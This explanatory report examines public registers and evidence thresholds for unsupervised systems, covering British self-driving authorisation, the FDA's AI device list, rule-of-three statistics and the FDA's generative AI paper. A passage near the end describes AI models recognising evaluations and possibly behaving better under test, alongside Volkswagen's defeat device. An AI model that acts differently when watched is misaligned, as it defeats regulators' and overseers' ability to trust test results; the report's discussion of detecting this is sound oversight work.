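Britain also has an older list, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that the list is for vehicles that can safely drive themselves in a mode that "does not need to be monitored". It is effectively an approval register, and a pilot taxi could appear on it before the new register opens. The government's page for the list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, states that the minister "will publish" the vehicles.

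The government prepared a *Sample* of the older list for April 2021, when manufacturers were to start checking the list as they registered automated vehicles. Its columns include the type approval number, manufacturer, type, variant, version, decision date and "comments/restrictions". These identify the vehicle precisely, but any restrictions on roads, weather or speed would have to go in the comments column. The sample has no column for the human role, the evidence or a review date.

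### Germany and China

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a driverless vehicle its operating permit, and another authority, usually at state level, approves the area where it will run. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. Since 2017, German law has had a separate category for cars whose driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to.

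This division lets one vehicle permit serve many towns, while officials who should know the local roads judge each area. But a reader has to find two decisions, and the vehicle can't run if either lapses. London's taxis will eventually have the same complication, because the authorisation will specify where the vehicle can drive itself and the passenger permit will specify where the company may carry passengers. The service can run only where the two areas overlap, so an entry's map should show the overlap.

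In December 2025 China's industry ministry conditionally approved two car models, each for named expressways in one city. Changan's Deepal may drive itself in a single lane of congested traffic at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox may do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. In both cars a driver must be ready to take over on request, so the closest British equivalent is a feature with a user-in-charge.

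The Chinese permissions are short but specific enough that anyone can check them using a speedometer and road signs. The German rules described here date from 2017 and 2021, and the Chinese permissions date from December 2025. Either country may have changed them since.

### What goes wrong with the FDA list

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is the largest of the existing lists based on a regulator's decisions. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most of the list's problems come from how the agency compiles it.

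The FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions and in device classifications, so it could miss a device whose maker described the software without using those terms. The agency encourages companies to mention AI in their summaries. An approval register avoids this problem if listing is part of the approval, as it will be in Britain.

The FDA updates the list at irregular intervals, and each update is already out of date when it appears. *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*, in Radiology Business, reported that the update in the first week of December 2025 covered approvals from mid-July to the end of September. When MedTech Dive downloaded the list on 11 May 2026, the FDA had last updated it on 4 March. The latest decision in the update of 4 September 2026 was from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs. The newest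 decisions in the December and September updates were therefore about nine weeks old. This delay may not matter to a researcher counting devices, but a hospital checking a new product could wrongly conclude that it had no clearance.

The list also uses the same format for very different products. On 11 September 2025 the FDA cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, which alerts consumers, and a GE scanner that trained hospital staff operate. LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images, has the same kind of entry as software that only assists a radiologist. Specialists can learn something from the product code, but a patient can't be expected to know that QAS means triage and notification software.

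The list doesn't even have a column for the legal route to market, although the route affects how much evidence a company has to provide. FDA Law Blog calculated in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices then listed, or 96%, had come through the route for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Readers who follow the link to a device's record may not learn how well the device works. The FDA warns that the public summaries leave out most of the information that may be in an application. Independent evidence is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the devices cleared by early December 2025.

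| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes for patients, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde audited the evidence for the devices rather than the transparency of the list, and this kind of search misses any trial whose record can't be matched to a product. A device that sharpens scans may not need a trial that measures deaths. But readers can't tell from the list which three devices have evidence on patient outcomes, or which 34 have a registered trial.

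The FDA plans to explore ways to tag devices that use large language models or similar general-purpose AI, but Mesko reports that the agency had authorised no such devices by September 2026. A column showing who must review each device's output would be more useful to hospitals now. It should also be fairly easy to add, because the FDA already clears each device for a stated intended use.

### Trade secrets and security

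Companies will object to publishing some of what an entry needs, and British law already gives them some protection. Under section 42 of the Act, anyone who receives information that a company has to share under its authorisation commits an offence by disclosing it, unless regulations or another law allow the disclosure. A general permission does not normally cover a disclosure that would harm someone's commercial interests, unless the rule provides otherwise or the person disclosing the information reasonably considers it necessary for the rule's purpose. A minister who wants accident figures in the register should therefore write that into the regulations, rather than leave officials to weigh each disclosure against the risk of prosecution.

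Companies can reasonably keep their source code, sensor designs and raw test recordings secret, because rivals could copy them and passengers would learn little from them. The test results and the limits of the approval should be public, because passengers and other road users bear the risk. Mileage figures can show competitors how busy a service is, but crash counts mean little without them, so the regulator could publish mileage a few months late or round it. If the regulator withholds something, it should record in the entry what kind of information is missing and why.

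Omitting the software version from an entry would do more damage than publishing it, because nobody outside the company could check that the approved release was the one in use. Publishing the version could help an attacker who knows of a flaw in that release, but the regulator can keep the details of a flaw confidential until the company has repaired it. If the flaw makes a certain tunnel unsafe in the meantime, the entry can exclude the tunnel without describing the flaw.

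### Making entries readable by software

The FDA lets anyone download its list as a CSV, Excel or XML file. But a hospital's software can't use these files to determine which patients a device is for, because the columns don't include that information.

A good approval register would record the limits in a form that software can use. Each entry would have a permanent reference number, fixed terms for weather and road types, and a map file. The vehicle's geofence could use the same file, so that the public map would show the same area that was programmed into the car.

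The British minister must impose requirements that reduce the chance of someone using a vehicle without knowing that its authorisation has changed. A car could check the register before each journey and disable self-driving if its entry had been suspended. It would need to store a recent copy in case the connection failed, and the entry would need a digital signature so that the car could detect a forgery.

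Old versions of an entry must stay available. An insurer dealing with a crash in May needs the limits that applied in May, and a register that shows only current limits can't provide them. The history would also show whether a regulator was steadily widening a system's approved setting or repeatedly having to narrow it.

### Stopping unlisted systems from borrowing the label

A register does little good if companies can describe unlisted products as self-driving. From 7 January 2027, British marketing aimed at vehicle users may apply eight terms only to vehicles that are authorised or on the 2018 Act's list:

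- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

The restriction also covers grammatical variants of the protected words and any word close enough to be mistaken for one. Simmons & Simmons explain that a company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", since that describes a single function and doesn't suggest that the whole car drives itself. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect.

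A company could avoid all eight terms and still mislead people, for instance with a film of a driver asleep at the wheel. The Act therefore has a second offence, which covers marketing likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The court must assume that it can't, so a carmaker that had skipped authorisation couldn't defend itself by proving that its car drove itself safely. It could still argue that it had taken all reasonable precautions against confusing people. The part of the Act containing this offence was not yet in force in July 2026.

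Tesla has already changed a name that would have been a problem. In November 2026, it renamed its driver-assistance system in Europe from FSD (Full Self-Driving) to Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the change to the company's attempt to win approval in the EU and UK, not specifically to the marketing rules.

Other fields could copy the British approach, but they would have to choose carefully which words to restrict. Reserving "autonomous" for listed medical software would be reasonable if the register covered every kind of medical software that can work alone. If it covered only software that renews prescriptions, the rule would stop the maker of a legally cleared eye-screening device from accurately calling it autonomous.

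### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented, including the town, the companies and every figure. It follows the British division between the responsible entity and the operator and adds the details the Act leaves open.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | AV-0412, approved |
| System and version | Tern T2 taxi, hardware variant B, driving software 4.3.1 |
| Function | Carries up to four passengers with nobody in the driving seat |
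| Mode | No user-in-charge. Self-driving starts when the operator dispatches the taxi with its doors shut, and ends when the taxi has parked |
| Approved places | Public roads inside Eastmere map 7, except level crossings and the Harbour Tunnel |
| Approved circumstances | Day and night, up to 40 mph. Not in snow, on flooded roads or where visibility is below 100 metres |
| Action at the limits | The taxi stops in the nearest safe place and contacts the operator |
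| Responsible entity | Tern Autonomy Ltd |
| Operator | Eastmere Cabs Ltd, with a 24-hour telephone number |
| Remaining human role | Nobody watches the driving. Remote staff answer calls within 60 seconds and may suggest a route, but may not steer or brake |
| Conditions | Report every injury crash within 24 hours. Keep a recovery crew within 30 minutes of every taxi |
| Evidence | 3 injury crashes in 20 million miles in Eastmere and three similar towns. Careful human drivers would be expected to have 8. With 95% confidence, the taxi's true rate is below 7.8 per 20 million miles |
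| Outside the assessment | Protection of passengers from assault, and help for passengers who fall ill |
| Withheld | Sensor designs and raw test recordings (commercial); results of security tests (security) |
| Dates | Approved 6 March 2028. Last changed 9 June 2028. Review due by 6 March 2030 |
| History | 9 June 2028: regulator excluded the Harbour Tunnel after two taxis lost their position there |

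The evidence row lets readers see how narrowly the taxi passed, which an entry that said only "safer than a human driver" would not. A fourth crash would have raised the upper limit to about 9.2, so the taxi would have failed if the regulator required a limit below 8.

Most passengers won't read a 16-row entry at the kerb, so a code on the taxi's door could open a short version with the status, the map, the operator's telephone number and the warning about what the regulator didn't assess. Insurers and police would use the full entry.

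Prescription software would need different limits in the same fields. The field for approved places would instead list drugs, doses and clinics, and the circumstances field would cover the patient's age, other medicines and recent test results. The human role field would specify which patients the software must pass to a doctor and how soon the doctor must respond. If the product relied on another company's language model, the version field would also have to identify that model.

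## Setting the evidence threshold

An evidence threshold is the result a system must reach, with a stated statistical confidence, before a regulator adds it to the register. To set one, the regulator has to decide what to compare the system with, which harms to count, what rate of harm to tolerate, how confident to be that the true rate is lower, and which groups of users to check separately. Statistics can help with the last two decisions, but the first three are judgements about what the public should accept.

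### Choosing the comparator

The comparator is what the regulator measures the system against. For software that renews prescriptions, it could be an ordinary doctor, a specialist or what happens to patients now, which for some is a long wait without medicine. Suppose ordinary doctors make a serious error in 4 of every 1,000 renewals and specialists in 1, while 20 of every 1,000 patients who can't get an appointment come to serious harm. Software that makes 3 serious errors per 1,000 renewals would be safer than an ordinary doctor and much safer than the wait, but less safe than a specialist.

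The natural comparison is with the care or driver the system would replace. In a town with no doctor, however, almost any system would pass that test, and approving one might reduce the town's chance of ever getting a doctor. A regulator could accept the lower standard there but limit approval to places with no alternative.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA has floated two comparators for medical software whose answers have no single correct form: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician in practice. A regulator may well need both, because the panel can establish what should have happened in each case, and the median clinician's rate of agreement with the panel can then serve as the pass mark.

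### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law uses human drivers as the comparator for automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the minister must frame the statement of safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that roads will be safer overall than without them. The Act also defines driving "safely" as driving to an "acceptably safe standard", which leaves someone else to set a numerical threshold. The Department for Transport expects the Vehicle Certification Agency to consider the statement when it authorises vehicles, and the regulator of vehicles in use to consider it afterwards. The statement will also inform a yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform overall.

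The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, in which a court decides whether one driver, on one occasion, fell below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test without knowing how often such drivers crash, but a regulator needs that rate to set a threshold. Crash statistics don't give it because they cover all drivers, including drunk drivers, who are involved in roughly one in six road deaths in Great Britain.

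One way to estimate careful drivers' crash rate is to remove careless drivers from the statistics. In a hypothetical city, drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles. If drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 40 of those crashes but only 10 million of the miles, everyone else has 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 67 per 100 million. A self-driving taxi with 80 crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but still fail the British standard.

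The estimate of 10 million miles of distracted driving is the weak point, because police often record why a driver crashed, but nobody records how far distracted people drive without crashing. If the true figure were 20 million, the standard would be 75 crashes instead of 67. Careless drivers also run into careful ones, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count those crashes.

The other approach is to model a good driver's reactions. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does this for a few motorway situations, such as a car cutting in, by assuming an attentive driver who takes about three-quarters of a second to start braking after noticing the danger. Such a model gives a clear pass or fail, but only in situations that someone thought to include. A regulator could sensibly use models until a vehicle has driven many miles, and crash rates after that.

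### Which harms to count

The choice of which harms to count can change the result as much as the choice of comparator. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at traffic lights, including an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. The crash killed a person in another vehicle. A count of fatal crashes involving driverless taxis would include this one, even though the taxi was stationary.

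If the regulator counts only crashes that are the taxi's fault, someone has to judge fault in each case, and a taxi that is often hit because it brakes oddly may look blameless. Counting every crash avoids both problems, as long as the figures for human drivers also include every crash. The regulator should set separate limits for deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries, because otherwise a taxi could offset a serious injury by avoiding a dozen minor collisions.

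Medical software can do harm by being too cautious as well as by missing disease. Software that sent every patient to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would fill the emergency department with people who didn't need to be there. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper treats needless escalation as a harm and excessive refusal to answer as a failure.

### How much harm to tolerate

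The simplest limit is the rate for human drivers, but there are reasons to demand better from a machine. A faulty software release can make the same mistake in every car on the same day, and pedestrians have no say in whether they share a street with these cars. Estimates of the human rate may also be too high, in which case a machine that only just matched them would be less safe than human drivers.

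The opposing argument is that delay also causes deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario. But the model assumes the cars are 10% safer, and detecting so small a difference in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator that sets its limit just below the human death rate may therefore approve a car that is slightly more dangerous than the average human driver.

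A standard of "at least as good as a doctor" also needs a margin, because no finite test can prove exact equality. If doctors make errors in 1% of cases, a regulator might accept software when it is 95% confident that the software's error rate is below 1.5%. Software that made 20 errors in 2,000 cases would pass, since the upper bound on its true error rate is about 1.45%. It would fail with 10 errors in 1,000 cases, because the smaller sample raises the upper bound to 1.7% even though the observed error rate is the same.

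### How much a clean record proves

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

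Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean run would be less than one in 20.

Suppose doctors check 250 prescription renewals and find no serious errors. The 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is then about 3/250, or 1.2%, so a service that handles a million renewals a year could still make 12,000 serious errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

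Each failure in the test raises the number of cases needed:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

The invented taxi in the specimen entry had three crashes in 20 million miles, and the same arithmetic gave its upper limit of 7.8.

A short test can also reject good systems. If the regulator requires 3,000 cases with no serious error, software with a true serious-error rate of 0.05%, which is half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Companies with good products therefore benefit from a longer test that allows a few errors.

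Repeated attempts make it more likely that software will pass by luck. Software exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a company that tested it on 14 fresh sets of cases would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. The regulator should require companies to announce every test in advance and should count the failed ones.

The rule assumes that cases are independent. Three thousand renewals for 300 patients contain less information than 3,000 renewals for 3,000 different patients, because software that misreads one patient's record will probably misread it every time.

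### What driverless fleets have shown

Road deaths are so rare that the rule of three requires a very large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

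British roads are safer, so the test would take longer there. In 2023, 1,624 people died on them in about 334 billion vehicle miles. To show that it matches that rate, the same fleet would have to drive more than 600 million miles without a death, which would take 28 years. A standard based on careful and competent drivers would be even harder to meet.

Regulators therefore have to rely partly on less serious crashes. If careful drivers have 40 injury crashes per 100 million miles, as the specimen entry assumes, 7.5 million miles without an injury crash would be enough. The 100 cars would cover that in about four months. But a machine may have a different mix of crashes from people. A car could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast, unlit road.

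Waymo has the most extensive published record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. There were so few serious-injury crashes that the true reduction in them could have been from about 40% to nearly 100%.

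Insurance claims give similar results. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues examined 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. The agreement is reassuring because claims partly reflect who was at fault, while Kusano's team counted crashes regardless of blame. Waymo's advantage was almost as large when the insurance study compared it with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

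These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than ordinary drivers in those places. They don't settle whether a driverless taxi meets the British standard, for several reasons:

- The main comparison is with drivers in general, including careless ones.
- Company staff wrote the crash study and took part in the insurance study.
- The miles come from a few American cities with little snow.
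- Waymo changed its software during those miles, so no single version earned the whole record.
- Another company's cars could perform much worse.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had between one and two deaths over that distance, so even no deaths would have been only weak evidence that Waymo's death rate was lower.

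### Checking groups separately

A system can have a low overall error rate and still have a high one for a particular group of users. If the renewal software handles 3,000 cases without a serious error, its overall rate is put below 0.1%. But if only 150 of the patients had kidney disease, the upper bound for them is 3/150, or 2%. Their error rate could be 20 times the limit without the test revealing it.

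Requiring the same proof for every group soon becomes impractical. With ten groups, the company would need 30,000 cases. If the regulator allowed no errors, software with an error rate one-tenth of the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing in every group.

A regulator can instead choose in advance the few groups for whom an error is most likely or most dangerous, and require extra cases from them. It can accept a looser bound for other groups and publish that bound. If a company can't find enough patients with kidney disease, the register entry should exclude those patients until the company can.

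### The trial behind the first unsupervised eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening result on its own. Its trial is an example of an evidence threshold for a narrow medical task.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known history of the eye disease at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training, and the software reported whether each patient had more than mild disease. A specialist reading centre judged the same patients from more detailed images without seeing the software's results. The main analysis covered the 819 participants with usable results from both.

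The investigators set two thresholds before the trial, one for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and one for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears).

| Measure | Preset threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

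Both results exceeded their thresholds, but only specificity did so clearly. The interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish with 95% confidence that the software detects at least 85% of cases. Only 198 participants had the disease. The trial would have needed about 900 such participants, with the same observed sensitivity, for the whole interval to be above 85%. A register entry should therefore state whether the regulator applied the threshold to the best estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

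The FDA has since cleared at least two other systems for the same task, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink received certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Skin Analytics announced in 2025 that its DERM software had received certification to assess suspicious skin lesions without a dermatologist. There may be others, since neither the FDA nor the EU marks unsupervised devices on a public list. Each of these systems interprets one type of image, so a regulator can collect thousands of similar cases and find out the right answers.

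### The FDA's ideas for open-ended systems

Generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to almost any request, is much harder to test this way. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, suggested possible methods and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications, or address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

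The paper begins with a grid for assessing risk. One axis covers what the software does, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
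- It takes action fully autonomously.

The other axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists some of the paper's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash is low on the grid. Advising a patient how to adjust an insulin dose is high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

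In the insulin example, no clinician reviews the advice before the patient acts on it, and the patient may be unable to tell whether it is wrong. A register limited to software at the top level of the FDA's grid would omit this software. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move the software to a lower level, because the FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that risk could rise when a generalist rather than a specialist uses the software, or when a long conversation gradually turns from information into instructions.

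Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence it might expect in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to its three existing device classes.

### Ten benchmark elements

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, which borrows from the way medicine trains and assesses doctors. It would begin with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of standard tests that involve no patient care. The company would test the finished product as it intends to deploy it, because results for the underlying model alone don't show how the product behaves. The tests would draw on ten elements, chosen to suit the product's use and risk. Innolitics describes them as follows:

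| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Whether the software spots an emergency in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Whether users can push it beyond its approved job, and whether it refuses too much |
| Calibration and deferral | Whether it admits uncertainty and defers to a clinician |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
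| Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks the right questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses, unit conversions and implausible measurements |
| Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it encourages them to trust it too much |
| Robustness | Whether answers stay consistent when a tester repeats or rewords a question |
| Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
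| Agentic competence | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool fails and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

For unsupervised use, escalation and deferral matter most, because the limits of an approval depend on them. The regulator should set a separate minimum for each element that could cause serious harm, because good marks for communication can't compensate for a tenfold dosing error.

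Companies would have to set their methods and pass marks in advance. The experts judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA suggests the same rule would apply if another AI model did the judging. An AI judge would make it affordable to test many thousands of conversations, but a regulator would still need clinicians to check a sample of its verdicts, since a judge and a product with similar training may miss the same errors.

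### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't fully predict how software will perform with real patients, so the FDA also describes five ways to confirm the results. They run from the least to the most rigorous:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the software on information from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The software works on live cases, but its answers stay hidden and don't affect care.
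3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors present symptoms, as they do in medical exams.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge how the software handled real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Investigators plan a study in advance and follow patients through it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. Software that makes high-stakes decisions on its own probably should have one, because the earlier methods can't fully show what happens when patients act on its answers. In shadow deployment, for example, nobody learns whether a patient would have misunderstood the advice. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were closer.

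Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and notes that they have precedents with other devices, but says the FDA has not worked out how large the studies should be and doesn't discuss how companies should derive the requirements their pass marks depend on. Lenz says the FDA should arguably have dealt with those requirements first. The rule of three offers a starting point for sample sizes when the harm is a clear failure, but not when clinicians disagree about whether an answer was wrong.

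Some generative software may reach the market before the FDA settles any of this. Mesko counted no authorised devices based on large language models by September 2026, but Innolitics describes one, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, while a fixed protocol makes the clinical decisions under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may differ because the language model doesn't make the decisions. This design makes an evidence threshold easier to set, since the company can test the protocol exhaustively and limit the harm the conversation can do.

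### What commenters told the FDA

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is a detailed response from business. The Chamber supports a two-axis grid but says the boundary between giving information and directing action is too vague. Two companies could describe similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for judging them. It wants objective criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine.

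The Chamber also fears sudden jumps in what the FDA requires, because companies would then design products to fall just inside an easier category. Requirements can rise gradually across a grid, but an approval register always involves some jump because a regulator either approves software for unsupervised use or doesn't. The regulator can make the jump smaller by approving software for a small setting on modest evidence and requiring more evidence for a larger one.

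The Chamber objects to testing for general "competency". It would rather test whether software can perform specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate, and wants the tests to identify where the software is unreliable. Task-specific tests suit a register because each entry has to name a function. The Chamber is less convincing when it argues that the FDA shouldn't presume patient-facing software to be riskier. It is right that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is safer than one that immediately changes a dose. But when no clinician checks the answer before it reaches the patient, the company should have to show that patients can notice and survive the software's mistakes.

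Groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). If the FDA agreed, developers would bear more of the cost of meeting a threshold and hospitals would bear less.

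The disagreement predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### How a system can pass and still be unsafe

The mix of test cases can make a system look more reliable than it will be in use, even when every measurement is correct. About 24% of the people in the IDx-DR analysis had the disease. At that rate, and with the trial's sensitivity and specificity, roughly three in four of the patients the software flagged would have it. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had the disease, only one in three of the patients it sent to a specialist would have it. The regulator should therefore recalculate the results for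 the population in the approved setting.

Choosing test cases is even harder for open-ended software, because no one can list everything patients might type. A company could test the software on tidy descriptions written by doctors, while real patients leave out their other medicines or describe chest pain as indigestion. Shadow deployment would reveal some of these differences before anyone relied on the answers.

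Test questions can also leak, because language models learn from vast amounts of text that may include published benchmarks and their answers. Suppose a model has seen 40% of a test and answers all of those questions correctly, but gets only 80% of the others right. It will score 88% and clear a pass mark of 85%. The FDA's discussion paper also warns that models can saturate public benchmarks, meaning nearly all models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish good models from bad ones. At the agency's 2024 meeting, the FDA's Aldo Badano had already described benchmarks as useful for large comparisons but vulnerable to overfitting, in which a model does well on the test without being equally good at the task.

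The regulator can keep part of the test secret and write new questions for each round. Much lower scores on the new questions than on the old ones would suggest that the old ones had leaked. Because newcomers can't prepare properly for a test they have never seen, the regulator should publish sample questions and its marking rules.

An average accuracy score can hide rare but disastrous errors. Two prescription-renewal systems might each make 10 errors in 2,000 cases and score 99.5%, but they are not equally safe if one delays 10 refills by a day while the other delays nine and renews a drug that has started to destroy a patient's kidneys. With one such error in 2,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 420. Dangerous situations seldom arise in ordinary cases, so the regulator should add many deliberately difficult ones to the test. It should report those results separately, because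 the failure rate on difficult cases doesn't show how often patients will experience such a failure.

The hardest problem is a system that behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. About 11 million cars had the software, and many had passed type approval. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

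An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model that can recognise a test has the means to behave better during it, though it won't necessarily do so.

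If a system behaves differently when it is being tested, adding more test cases won't help, because the rule of three is valid only if the system handles test cases and live cases the same way. A regulator could instead mix unmarked test cases into live work and compare the results with those from the official test. If the system made clearly more errors on the unmarked cases, the regulator should refuse approval even if the official score was above the threshold.

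## Choosing who checks the evidence

A company that wants its driverless taxi on the register will produce most of the evidence, because only the company has records of millions of miles of driving and the engineers who can explain them. The regulator has to decide who checks that evidence and who runs any further tests. Existing regulators use four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What the regulator does before use | Example |
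|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator tests | Government staff | Runs the tests and decides | Britain's driving test for people |
| Third party tests | An outside laboratory that the authorities have vetted | Reviews the laboratory's report and decides | European vehicle type approval |
| Maker declares compliance | The maker, using a method the regulator has accepted | Accepts or rejects the declaration | FAA rules for drone flights over people |
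| Maker certifies itself | The maker | Nothing | American rules for new cars |

Some regulators mix these approaches. For example, the FDA's staff decide on each new type of device, but they mostly review trials that the maker ran.

Suppose a taxi company omits from its figures every crash in which its taxi was stationary. Government testers could discover this by asking for the raw records. An outside laboratory could too, though it might hesitate to accuse a customer. If the company only files a declaration, the regulator will find out only by inspecting the underlying records. If the company certifies itself, it may be that nobody checks the records until someone sues.

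### How Europe approves a type of vehicle

Type approval is the most developed form of third-party testing. The maker designs the vehicle, a technical service (usually a commercial testing company) tests it, and a government approval authority decides. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), they go through these steps:

1. The authority assesses the maker's quality management, to see whether its factories can build every vehicle to the approved design.
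2. The maker applies to the authority in one member state and submits its documents.
3. The technical service tests sample vehicles in its own laboratory, or supervises tests at the maker's site.
4. The authority reviews the results and grants or refuses the approval, which is valid throughout the EU.
5. The authority keeps checking that vehicles leaving the factory match the approved type.

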